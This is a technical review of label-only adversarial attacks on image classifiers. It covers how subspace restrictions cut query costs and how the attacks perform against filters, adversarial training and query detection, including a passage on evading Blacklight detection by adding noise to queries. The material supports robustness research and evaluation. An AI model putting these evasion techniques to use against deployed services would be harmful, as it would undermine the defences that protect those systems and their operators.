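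LGC requires less. It uses one existing autoencoder, trained on ImageNet pictures, and needs no gradients to train it. The same autoencoder also worked on Places365, a collection of scenes. Against a ResNet-50, LGC's median norm after 10,000 queries was 1.96, compared with 5.37 for HopSkipJump. But the choice of autoencoder can matter. In targeted attacks on the ViT, replacing the VGG16-based autoencoder with a ResNet-50-based one raised LGC's mean norm at 10,000 queries from 6.3 to 10.9. The median rose only from 5.6 to 6.2, so a minority of pictures caused most of the increase in the mean.

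### Has anyone compared them on equal terms?

The NonLinear-BA paper comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its AE and VAE use the same number of latent dimensions as QEBA and attack the same pairs with the same budgets. They also learn from the same gradients as QEBA-I, so the comparison between learned linear and nonlinear maps matches dimension, data and budget. The comparison with cosine patterns matches dimension and budget but not data, because QEBA-F doesn't learn from the gradients. For the LGC comparison, even the dimension is unknown because the paper doesn't state k. Zhang and colleagues use a GAN too, but they also change the scale of the perturbations, so their results don't isolate the effect of learning.

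A fairer test would let the cosine attack learn from the same data. An attacker could measure how much energy the 500,000 training gradients have at each frequency, then draw the cosine weights with matching strengths. If a decoder with the same n still needed fewer queries, it must have learned something beyond the average spectrum, such as where in the image the gradients concentrate. Neither paper reports this test.

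## How small can the subspace be, and what does the restriction cost?

A block with 1/64 of the cosine patterns still contains small successful changes for nearly every ImageNet picture. In a white-box test by Guo and colleagues, the changes found in such a block were about 1.6 times as long as in the full space. With 1/1,024 of the patterns, the attack failed on almost half of the pictures. Several attacks keep a quarter of the frequencies along each side of the picture, or 1/16 of all patterns.

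### The shortest successful change inside a subspace

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance h from the original, the shortest successful change inside a subspace has length h/γ, as with the margins in each frequency band. For the earlier normal (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), with h = 3 and the first two coordinates as the subspace, γ is 0.6 and the shortest change is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5.

At γ = 0.5, the final ℓ2 distortion doubles and the MSE quadruples. If an unrestricted attack could succeed on an image with an MSE of 0.0003, the restricted attack would need 0.0012, which is above Guo and colleagues' success limit of 0.001.

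An untargeted attack can do better than this because it can choose among the boundaries of many classes. Suppose the nearest boundary is 1 unit away with γ = 0.2, and the boundary of another class is 1.5 units away with γ = 0.6. Inside the subspace, the first is 5 units away and the second only 2.5, so the attack should aim for the second class.

### The price of a random subspace

A random subspace of dimension n has γ of about √(n/d), so the shortest successful change within it is about √(d/n) times as long as h. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this with explicit bounds. For a classifier with L classes and flat boundaries, the shortest change in the subspace lies between √ζ₁ × √(d/n) × h and √ζ₂ × √(d/n) × h with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)p. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on n and the chosen value of p, and both approach 1 as n grows.

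With 1,000 classes, n = 2,352 and p = 0.00001, the limits are 7.5h and 8.6h, and they hold with at least 98% probability. A random subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions therefore makes the smallest change about eight times as long.

The proof also covers curved boundaries if they bend very gently, with a radius of curvature of at least roughly 370h. The limits in this example then widen to about 6.5h and 12.5h. Real networks followed the simple rule closely. Fawzi and colleagues measured the shortest change in random subspaces for 1,000 images per network and divided it by the rule's prediction. At 1/64 of the dimensions, the average ratio was 1.03 for two ImageNet networks, 1.01 for a small network trained on MNIST, and 1.06 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

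The restriction increases the required perturbation more under an ℓ∞ limit if the attacker may change only a random selection of colour values. On a flat boundary, the effect of such an attack depends on the sum of the absolute values of the normal's components at the selected positions. With 1/64 of the positions, that sum is about 1/64 of the total, so each selected value must change about 64 times as much. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tested this kind of restriction with white-box attacks on a ResNet-50. The curves of success against the size limit had nearly the same shape for all subspace dimensions and differed mainly in scale. When very few values could change, the attack had difficulty succeeding even with a large limit.

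### The price of low-frequency blocks

Guo and colleagues measured how much the restriction to low frequencies increases distortion in the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that minimises a weighted sum of a classification loss and the distortion. They confined the attack to a block of low-frequency cosine patterns by dropping the gradient's high-frequency coefficients. The table adds to their results the equivalent ℓ2 norms and the growth that √(d/n) predicts for a random subspace.

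| Block in each colour | n | Success | Average MSE (× 0.0001) | Equivalent ℓ2 | Growth | Growth, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 (everything) | 150,528 | 100% | 0.278 | 2.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.694 | 3.23 | 1.58 | 8 |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 | 4.92 | 2.41 | 16 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 | 4.85 | 2.37 | 32 |

If the boundary is flat, the growth equals 1/γ, so γ is about 1/1.58 = 0.63 for the 28 × 28 block. The block therefore holds 40% of the normal's squared length in 1.6% of the dimensions. A random subspace of the same size would have raised the average MSE to about 0.0018, above the success limit for label-only attacks.

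The last row can't be used in this way. The 14 × 14 block contains the 7 × 7 block, so for any picture the smallest change in the 7 × 7 block can't be smaller than the smallest change in the 14 × 14 block. The lower average in the last row therefore probably covers only the 56% of pictures on which the attack succeeded. The same selection may also slightly lower the average for the 14 × 14 block, for which the growth implies a γ of 0.42.

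The failures also show the limits of the flat-boundary model, in which an attack with any γ above zero eventually succeeds because it can always move farther. In real images, colour values must stay between 0 and 1, and a boundary can curve away before a long perturbation reaches it. The attack's penalty on distortion may also have kept it from moving far enough. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to a subspace too small to contain successful changes.

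Even the value of 0.63 is uncertain. The white-box attack can pick the class whose boundary is easiest to reach within the block, as in the example with two classes, so the nearest boundary may have a lower γ. The averages also give the most weight to images that need large changes.

There is also evidence that the white-box attack did not find the smallest changes. The score-based attack *GSBAᴷ* starts at the original image and adds only weighted sums of low-frequency patterns, so its perturbations stay in its subspace. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, its perturbations after 30,000 queries had an ℓ2 norm below 1 for 87.9% of images, below 2 for 99.3%, and below 4 for all of them. The root mean square of these norms can't exceed 1.2. Guo and colleagues' white-box attack averaged 2.05 without any restriction, even though the smallest perturbation in the full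 space can't be larger than the smallest in a subspace. Different network weights could explain some of the gap. If the white-box attack's norms were too large by the same factor in every row, the ratios in the table and the estimates of γ would still hold.

A γ of 0.63 also seems too high for the boundary points where label-only attacks make their estimates. If the 28 × 28 block had that γ at these points, QEBA's 56 × 56 block, which contains it, would have a γ at least as large, and QEBA should reduce queries at least 6.4-fold. Its measured savings correspond to a γ between 0.30 and 0.37. The white-box attack worked close to the original image, while QEBA starts from a photograph of another class and makes many of its estimates far from the original. A low-frequency block may capture more of the normal near the end of an attack than at the beginning.

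### Which attacks really stay in the subspace?

The h/γ limit applies strictly only if the whole perturbation lies in the subspace. The ℓ2 version of GeoDA meets this condition because it starts each move at the original image and follows an average of subspace samples. Clipping the colour values to the valid range can still add a small component outside the subspace.

GeoDA's ℓ∞ version leaves the subspace when it replaces each entry with its sign. For example, the earlier combination of the two coarsest waves, (−0.96, 0.19, 1.81, 2.96), becomes (−1, 1, 1, 1). The four waves in this new row have weights 1, −1.31, −1 and −0.54, so the two finer waves now account for 32% of the squared length.

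QEBA keeps a remainder of its starting picture. Let e be the difference between the current picture and the original. In each round the attack adds a step sv, with v in the subspace, and then moves back towards the original, which multiplies the whole difference by some factor t below 1:

e′ = t(e + sv)

Zhang and colleagues describe the same loop for all attacks of this family. The part of e outside the subspace never changes direction and only shrinks by the factor t. In the earlier example, the boundary is flat and 1 unit away, the picture is 50 units away, and the estimate has cosine 0.041. A step of 50 moves the picture from 1 to about 3.05 units along the normal, so the return to the boundary shrinks that outside part to about a third of its size.

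This remainder adds one fixed direction to the subspace. It barely changes the limit and mostly adds length that the attack still has to remove. In the example, the whole starting direction has a component of 1/50 = 0.02 along the normal. If the part outside the subspace has about the same component, it raises γ² from 0.25 to 0.2504 and lowers the smallest reachable distance from 2 to 1.998.

SurFree removes the old difference more gradually. A move by the angle θ multiplies it by about cos²θ, which is 0.75 at 30 degrees and 0.97 at 10 degrees.

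The low-frequency boundary attack starts from random noise, so it has the largest initial remainder outside the subspace. About 63/64 of the noise's squared length lies outside the 28 × 28 low-frequency block. Each sideways move adds smooth noise with a fifth of the current length, then scales the difference from the original image back to its previous length, which shrinks the starting noise by about 2%. After 100 successful moves, the starting noise accounts for 14% of the distance, even before counting the inward moves.

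### Choosing a size for each picture

Guo and colleagues tested fixed block sizes in the low-frequency boundary attack on 1,000 images. With large blocks, the average MSE dropped quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while with small blocks it fell more slowly but eventually became low. This is nearly the opposite of the flat-boundary model's prediction that a small block should make fast progress at first and then stop at a higher distortion than a large one.

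The fixed step size could explain the late stall. As the earlier analysis of this attack showed, a sideways move succeeds only if its component along the normal is larger than δh/(2D), where D is the current distance and δ is fixed at 0.2. This threshold rises as the picture gets closer to the original, while the typical component stays at γ/√n. Once the threshold reaches twice the typical component, only about one move in 44 succeeds. This happens at

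D = 0.05h√n/γ

That distance is 2.9h for a 14 × 14 block and 3.8h for a 28 × 28 block, using γ from the white-box test. For a 56 × 56 block it is at least 4.9h, even if the block captures the whole normal. An attack restricted to one of the larger blocks can therefore stall long before it reaches the limit of h/γ. Reducing δ over time might prevent this, but Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

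The fast early progress of the large blocks remains unexplained. Perhaps a minority of pictures have almost no successful directions in the smallest blocks, as the white-box failures suggest, and keep the average high.

Guo and colleagues respond to these differences with Hyperband, the per-picture selection method described earlier, which starts several runs and drops the worst half every 500 iterations. The candidates are blocks with sides of 56, 28, 14 and 7. In their plot, the average MSE under Hyperband fell quickly at first and kept falling later.

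The comparison doesn't show how much of this benefit comes from the choice of block size. With two runs per size, Hyperband would be down to a single run after 1,500 iterations, before large fixed blocks stalled. It would also have picked the best of eight random runs, which could help even if all eight used the same block size. A control with eight runs at the same block size would separate the two effects.

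The size of the subspace mattered much less for NES, the score-based attack that Guo and colleagues used. They kept the lowest half of the frequencies along each side of every image, which left 37,632 dimensions, and report that the results were not very sensitive to this setting.

### Choosing a size for each classifier

Zhang and colleagues choose one size for each classifier and dataset. Their attack, PSBA (Progressive-Scale enabled projective Boundary Attack), samples perturbations from a GAN trained on gradients of five reference networks. The scale is the resolution of the GAN's output, which the attack then enlarges to 224 × 224. The search for a scale goes like this:

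1. Train the generator at 7 × 7, and add layers to double its output resolution for each later scale.
2. Attack ten validation pairs at the current scale, for ten rounds with 100 samples each, and record the average MSE.
3. Move to the next scale if the average has not risen. Otherwise go back to the previous scale and stop.

The attack then uses this scale for all other pictures. Despite its name, it doesn't change the scale while it works on a picture.

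This search also needs labels from the target. To choose 28 × 28, the attacker must test four scales, up to 56 × 56, on ten pairs each. At about 1,000 queries per pair, that takes about 40,000 queries. Spread over the 50 pairs in the experiments, they would add 800 queries to each attack, which has a budget of 2,000. The published query counts don't seem to include these queries.

Zhang and colleagues support the search with a proof that a best scale exists. For a flat boundary and a linear map, they simplify the quantity to maximise to

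γₙ × (1 − Cn² ln(n/p))

Here γₙ is the captured share at dimension n, p is the probability that the bound fails, and C is a constant between 0 and 1. γₙ can't exceed 1, but the penalty grows without limit as n grows, so the best n should not be very large.

A best subspace size must exist because there are only finitely many to choose from. The more useful claim is that it lies between the extremes, but the bound is too loose to locate it. For a linear map that stretches all directions equally, the full version of the theorem gives a positive value only if n(n − 1) ln(n/p) is below 4B. With B = 100 labels and p = 0.1, that limits n to 9. A subspace of 2,352 dimensions would need about 14 million labels per estimate. The bound is this loose because the proof allows for a sample that points entirely along any one axis, although a typical component has length only 1/√n.

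The earlier rule for comparing block sizes is more practical. With few samples per estimate, doubling the block's side length helps only if γ more than doubles.

### Which scales won?

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of nine network architectures, 28 × 28 was the most common choice on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. On ImageNet, the attack worked best at 56 × 56 for eight of the nine networks and at 28 × 28 for the ResNet-18. The attack on the Face++ service also worked best at 56 × 56.

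The results for the enlarged MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures provide little evidence about the effect of discarding dimensions, because a scale of 28 × 28 matches the original resolution of an MNIST picture and has about three quarters as many pixels as an original CIFAR-10 picture.

The ImageNet choices are more informative because, by the rule above, 56 × 56 can beat 28 × 28 only if the smaller block has a γ below 0.5. This is further evidence that the white-box estimate of 0.63 doesn't hold at the boundary points of a targeted attack. But a GAN doesn't weight its directions equally, and a choice based on ten pairs could change with other pairs.

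The table gives success rates against a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs. The MSE limits are 0.01 for ImageNet and 0.0001 for CelebA.

| Dataset | Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA-S | PSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 20% |
| | 2,000 | 24% | 54% | 54% |
| | 5,000 | 74% | 90% | 92% |
| | 10,000 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| CelebA | 1,000 | 8% | 48% | 86% |
| | 2,000 | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| | 5,000 | 66% | 98% | 96% |
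| | 10,000 | 94% | 100% | 96% |

On ImageNet, PSBA did no better than QEBA, which used fixed 56 × 56 images. On CelebA, PSBA's success rate was 38 percentage points higher at 1,000 queries (4.4 standard errors), but QEBA had caught up by 5,000. PSBA's rate then stayed at 96%, possibly because its smaller subspace contained no small enough change for a few pictures, but a gap of two image pairs is too small to confirm this.

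The published CIFAR-10 success rates are not reliable enough for the same comparison. HopSkipJump's success rate against the ResNet-18 falls from 40% at 3,000 queries to 22% at 5,000, although the paper gives the same MSE limit for both. More queries should not lower the success rate when the limit is fixed.

PSBA's lead on CelebA reflects both the generator and the scale, but another experiment isolates the effect of the restriction. Zhang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the outputs of the generator trained at the full 224 × 224 resolution, which was nearly the worst of all scales. This alone improved the attack considerably, and an intermediate cut-off worked best. On MNIST, the filtered version beat all the other attacks in their comparison.

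### The default of one quarter per side

Later attacks, including CGBA and *GSBAᴷ* (2025), have mostly kept QEBA's setting of 1/16 of the patterns. But *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses 28 × 28 patterns in each colour, or 2,352 parameters.

The best subspace size should depend on the query budget. In the flat-boundary model, an attack in a subspace of dimension n gets close to its limit after roughly πn/2 labels, which is about 3,700 for a 28 × 28 block and 14,800 for a 56 × 56 block. If γ is 0.63 for the smaller block, an attack in the larger block needs between 6,000 and 15,000 labels to reach the smaller block's limit of 1.58h, depending on the larger block's γ. An attack in the full space would need about 95,000. If γ were lower for the smaller block, attacks in the larger blocks would need fewer labels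 to overtake it.

By this reasoning, a 28 × 28 block suits budgets of a few thousand queries, and a block covering a quarter of each side suits budgets of 10,000 or more. SurFree may be an exception, because it gained little from small subspaces at any budget. The model also implies that an attack could start with a small block and enlarge it as progress slows, which would combine fast early progress with lower final distortion. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this.

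## Do these attacks still work against defended and adversarially trained models?

Low-frequency attacks get past image filters that stop unrestricted attacks, but they need many more queries than on an undefended classifier. Adversarial training is a much stronger defence, and all label-only attacks succeed far less often against it. Searching in a subspace still seems to save queries, but it can't shorten the distance from an image to the decision boundary.

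A filtering defence alters each image before the classifier sees it, usually by removing fine detail. Adversarial training changes the classifier so that its decision boundaries lie farther from the training images.

### What a filter does to the boundary

The attacker's queries pass through both the filter and the classifier, so the labels depend on the decision boundary of the combined system. If an ideal filter removes all the fine cosine patterns and leaves the coarse ones unchanged, changes to the fine patterns have no effect on the label, and the normal to the combined system's boundary consists entirely of coarse patterns.

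Suppose the boundary has the earlier normal (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), a picture is 3 units from it, and a filter deletes the third coordinate. The combined system's normal is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and its boundary is 5 units from the picture. An attack restricted to the first two coordinates is unaffected, because the closest boundary point it could reach was already 5 units away. An unrestricted attack now has to travel 5 units instead of 3, and its samples still perturb the third coordinate, which no longer affects the output.

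Real filters also round values, which can erase small changes completely. JPEG compression applies the cosine transform to 8 × 8 pixel tiles and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. With the usual tables at quality 75, the step size for brightness is 8 for the flat pattern and about 50 for the finest patterns, when colour values run from 0 to 255.

At Guo and colleagues' success threshold, a typical colour value differs from the original by about 8, so a sideways move with δ = 0.2 in the low-frequency boundary attack changes a typical value by 1.6. Ordinary noise spreads this change evenly, adding about 1.6 to each of a JPEG tile's 64 coefficients. The finest coefficients of most photographs are close to zero, so JPEG rounds away the noise there. Noise from a 28 × 28 block puts nearly all its energy into the flat pattern of each tile, which changes by about 13, and most of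 that change survives rounding to multiples of 8.

### JPEG and 3-bit colour in 2018

Guo and colleagues tested the ordinary Boundary Attack and a low-frequency version against two filters, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly after filtering. One filter applied JPEG compression at quality 75, and the other reduced every colour value to 3 bits (eight levels). The ordinary attack made no progress against either filter. The low-frequency version reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, using no information about which filter was in place.

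The filters still slowed the low-frequency attack considerably. On the undefended classifier, the attack needed an average of 2,926 queries to reach an ℓ2 norm of 6.98. With a filter, the norm was about 12 after ten times as many queries.

Guo and colleagues had expected this result because denoising filters leave low frequencies mostly unchanged. That explanation fits JPEG better than 3-bit colour, which rounds each value independently of its neighbours. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of smooth noise, because the low-frequency attack had its large fixed step too, which matters more when a filter rounds away small changes.

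Smoothness wouldn't be enough for QEBA with its standard settings, because its test perturbations are so small that rounding would erase them. An attacker would have to test farther from the boundary point, where curvature causes more wrong labels.

Guo and colleagues describe these as the first successful black-box attacks on such filters. Sharma and colleagues' masked attacks, which used gradients, soon gave similar results against the filters from the 2017 competition. The newer label-only studies described below test adversarial training and query detection instead. In reviewing related work, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, list input filters among the defences researchers have explored, and add that attacks adapted to the defence have broken many of these defences.

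### How adversarial training affects a restricted attack

Two quantities decide how a restricted attack fares, the distance h from the original to the boundary and the captured share γ. In the flat-boundary model, the number of labels needed to bring the distortion from D₀ down to a target T is roughly

(πn/2) × (h/γ)² × (1/T² − 1/D₀²)

This follows from the earlier equation for progress per round, and it ignores the slowdown as the distortion nears its limit, h/γ. For an unrestricted attack, n becomes d and γ becomes 1. The ratio h/γ is the margin inside the subspace, so it determines both the smallest distortion an attack can reach and the number of labels it needs to get close to that distortion.

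The table gives invented examples for a 56 × 56 block, with a starting distance of 50 and a target of 6.

| Classifier | h | γ | Limit h/γ | Labels in the subspace | Labels in the full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,600 | 6,500 |
| Adversarially trained, γ rises | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 6,500 | 58,000 |
| Adversarially trained, γ falls | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | Target out of reach | 58,000 |

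In the second row, the restricted attack needs four times as many labels as in the first, but its advantage over the unrestricted attack grows from fourfold to ninefold. In the third row, it fails completely, even though the boundary is only 3 units away.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increases margins most at high frequencies. This suggests the second row is right, at least near the original image, where they measured the margins.

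### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

A label-only attack with smooth noise placed second in the targeted track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. More than 60 teams submitted attacks or classifiers. The organisers ran each attack against the five best classifiers at the time, using 200 images of 64 × 64 pixels and allowing 1,000 queries per image. They ranked attacks by the median ℓ2 norm of their perturbations.

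Brunner and colleagues, who submitted the entry, learned from other participants that most of the winning classifiers used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on images made to fool other networks. Denoising filters were "notably absent". The result is therefore evidence about adversarially trained models, although the defenders hadn't yet published their exact methods.

| Attack | Noise | Median ℓ2 norm |
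|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, untargeted | Ordinary | 11.15 |
| Random guessing, untargeted | Perlin | 4.28 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Ordinary | 20.2 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Perlin | 15.1 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Perlin, with surrogate gradients | 9.5 |

In the targeted attack, Perlin noise lowered the median by 25%, and gradients from two surrogate networks lowered it by a further 37%. Perlin noise accounts for slightly less than half of the total reduction. One of the surrogates was itself adversarially trained, which may be why surrogate gradients helped more here than in the same group's ImageNet experiments.

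Random guessing adds noise of a set length to the original image and shortens that length whenever the label changes, without following the decision boundary. Using Perlin noise reduced its median perturbation size by more than 60%, which was enough for a place in the top ten of the untargeted track.

Brunner and colleagues changed only the noise between the first two Boundary Attack entries, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of smooth noise against adversarially trained classifiers. But the competition always used the current top five classifiers, so the two entries may have faced different ones. There was also no undefended classifier for comparison. The final distortions were large, since a norm of 9.5 changes a typical colour value in a picture of this size by about 22 steps on a 255-step scale.

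### How often do label-only attacks succeed now?

*GuidedRay* compares targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture, one ordinary and two defended. The success rates below are for 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. None of these attacks uses a low-frequency subspace. Bounce, like HopSkipJump, estimates the boundary normal, while the GuidedRay attack searches among directions that change every colour value by the same amount.

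| Attack | Ordinary, 500 queries | Ordinary, 5,000 queries | Adversarially trained, 500 | Adversarially trained, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 51.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Bounce | 3.7% | 69.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 81.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |

The second defended classifier used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against robustness. *GuidedRay* reports almost the same rates for this classifier as for the first, with 1.3% for HopSkipJump and 5.7% for GuidedRay after 5,000 queries.

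Ten times as many queries raised HopSkipJump's success rate by 48 percentage points on the ordinary classifier and by 0.3 on the adversarially trained one. If poor estimates of the boundary's normal were the main obstacle, the extra queries should have helped on both. It seems more likely that, for the adversarially trained classifier, few images have a boundary with the target class within the perturbation limit. In that case, using a subspace to save queries wouldn't help much either. But GuidedRay's higher success rate shows that HopSkipJump missed some successful perturbations.

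Untargeted attacks do better than targeted ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested four untargeted attacks on adversarially trained WideResNets, using 200 images and at most 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump succeeded on 10.5% of images, RayS on 44.5%, ADBA on 45.0%, and their own frequency-based attack on 50.5%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 4.5%, 20.5%, 20.0% and 22.5%, respectively. The frequency-based attack's six-point lead over RayS on ImageNet is only 1.2 standard errors, so the clear difference is between HopSkipJump and the attacks that search among signs.

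### The same attack with and without a subspace

Liu, Shi and colleagues ran HopSkipJump in the full space and in a learned subspace, against both ordinary and defended models. To build the subspace, they computed a DenseNet-121's gradients on about 9,000 ImageNet images and used attribution maps to emphasise the pixels that mattered most to the network's decision. They then trained an autoencoder on the results. The attack draws its perturbations from the decoder, much as NonLinear-BA does.

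The evaluation used 100 correctly labelled pictures per model, and each attack ran until it was close to convergence. The ranges in the table cover four methods of making the attribution maps. The bird classifiers distinguish 200 species.

| Model | Training | Limit | Success, full space | Success, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Ordinary | ℓ2 of 2 | 34% | 80–83% |
| ResNet-50, birds | TRADES | ℓ2 of 2 | 26% | 74–76% |
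| ResNet-50, birds | Defensive distillation | ℓ2 of 2 | 43% | 72–77% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Adversarial, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 42% | 53–54% |
| WideResNet, ImageNet | Adversarial, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 24% | 40–43% |

The subspace helped on every model. On the bird images, it cut the median ℓ2 norm to about a third for both the ordinary and the TRADES network. The gaps on the two ImageNet models are smaller, at about 1.6 and 2.5 to 2.9 standard errors if the two attacks' rates are treated as independent. They are probably more reliable than that, because both attacks appear to have used the same images.

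The TRADES row is weak evidence about strongly defended models, because that network was barely harder to attack than the ordinary one. In the subspace, the median perturbation norm was 0.88 to 0.92 for the TRADES network, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the ordinary one. Liu, Shi and colleagues trained the TRADES network with a perturbation size of 5. If that is an ℓ2 norm on the usual scale, successful training should have made perturbations of norm 0.9 fail on most images.

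Defensive distillation, a separate defense from adversarial training, trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, which can make gradients hard for an attacker to use. A label-only attack doesn't need gradients. Without a subspace, its median perturbation norm was 2.65 against the distilled network and 2.64 against the ordinary one.

The ImageNet rows are better evidence because both networks came from published work on robustness, but there is no ordinary network with the same architecture and norm to compare them with. The closest comparison is an ordinary vision transformer attacked under an ℓ2 limit of 2, where the subspace raised success from 61% to about 80%. That gain of about 19 points is at the top of the range of gains for the robust networks, so adversarial training may reduce the benefit somewhat, but the different norms and architectures make this uncertain.

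This experiment includes no attack that uses low-frequency patterns, such as cosine patterns or enlarged small images, so the gain may depend on what the autoencoder learned. When Liu, Shi and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PCA on an undefended model, the attack did about as well as HopSkipJump in the full space, so reducing the number of dimensions wasn't enough by itself to improve the attack.

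They also treated each colour channel as a matrix and measured how much white-box attacks changed its singular values, which give the strength of the matrix's main patterns. The changes were more concentrated around zero for an adversarially trained network than for ordinary ones. This might suggest that a small subspace captures more of the robust network's normals, but it doesn't measure γ, because each picture's perturbation can have a simple structure without sharing directions with other pictures' perturbations.

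### Frequency-based starting directions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting direction and kept the rest of the attack fixed. Their search flips the signs of whole runs of equal neighbouring values, so the starting direction also determines how many runs there are to search. On ImageNet with 8 × 8 tiles, the frequency-shaped start has about 11,000 runs, while random signs would have about 75,000. Comparing the two starts is therefore similar to comparing a smaller search space with a larger one.

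These are the success rates after at most 500 queries. The second search, from ADBA, splits the image into fixed segments regardless of the start.

| Model | Search | Gaussian start | All pixels brighter | Frequency-shaped start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | By runs | 70.5% | 75.5% | 85.5% |
| Vision transformer | Fixed segments | 52.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | By runs | 42.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
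| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | Fixed segments | 16.5% | 45.0% | 28.5% |

With the search by runs, shaping the noise by frequency gained 15 points on the transformer but only 5 points, or about one standard error, on the robust network. With fixed segments, it gained 12 points on the robust network, or nearly three standard errors. Starting with every pixel brighter did much better than that.

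Uniform brightening might work because of the weakness to very low frequencies that Yin and colleagues found in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. It might also work because ADBA's search uses fixed segments, which suit a start without any pattern. Among tile sizes from 4 to 32 pixels, 16 was best for the robust network and 4 for the transformer, which also hints that coarser patterns work better on robust networks. But the two networks have different architectures too, so adversarial training may not be the cause.

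### Could a defender train against low-frequency attacks?

A defender could generate the attacks used for training inside the attacker's subspace. If this worked, it would increase h/γ, the distance to a flat boundary within the subspace, but not necessarily h, the distance in the full space. Suppose training keeps the label stable for every change of length up to 4 inside a subspace with γ = 0.5. If the boundary is flat, this guarantees only that it is at least 2 units away in the full space, so an attacker who searches the full space could still find a shorter change that alters the label.

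Liu, Shi and colleagues also propose training on low-rank perturbations, but to save memory. They would store each colour channel of a perturbation as the product of two thin matrices, so a 224 × 224 channel at rank 20 would take 8,960 numbers instead of 50,176. They leave the experiment to future work and report no measurements of this training method's robustness or accuracy on clean pictures.

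Training against low-frequency changes could reduce accuracy on ImageNet, where classifiers separate classes mainly by coarse features. Pushing the decision boundary away in low-frequency directions would discourage the network from using those features. Ordinary adversarial training may already have some of this effect, since it made CIFAR-10 classifiers less accurate under fog.

### Detecting the queries

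A service can also leave its classifier unchanged and look for attacks in the stream of queries. Blacklight computes a fingerprint of each submitted image and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer, with attacks limited to 100 queries. Blacklight caught every HopSkipJump attack, after about nine queries.

Their own attack was also detected in 76.5% of cases at first. Adding random noise to each query made the fingerprints differ, which reduced detection to zero and raised the success rate from 24.5% to 43%. A low-frequency subspace probably doesn't prevent detection by itself, because QEBA's test images around one boundary point are nearly identical, however smooth the differences between them.

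### Why a failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust

An attack that succeeds within the distortion limit proves that a small enough change exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none does. A restricted attack can fail because its subspace misses the nearest boundary, as in the invented example with h = 3 and a limit of 10. It can also run out of queries, or rounding can erase its small test perturbations.

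Testing a model with only one attack can make it look more robust than it is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet model with a budget of 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump failed on 89.5% of the images, while their own attack failed on 49.5%.

An evaluator should therefore run the same attack without the subspace restriction, and in at least one larger subspace, to see whether the restriction caused the failure. It also makes sense to run a label-only attack that works differently, such as RayS, and to continue until extra queries stop helping. Raising the distortion limit is a useful check on the attack itself, because almost any classifier should fail once the changes are large enough.

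An evaluator who owns the model should also attack it with gradients, since they give the direction of the normal to the decision boundary without thousands of queries. The attack has to include any filter. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the evaluator needs to replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then check the resulting images on the real system. If the filter is random, the attack should average gradients over many draws. Without these adjustments, a white-box attack could fail on a filtered model that the low-frequency boundary attack can fool.
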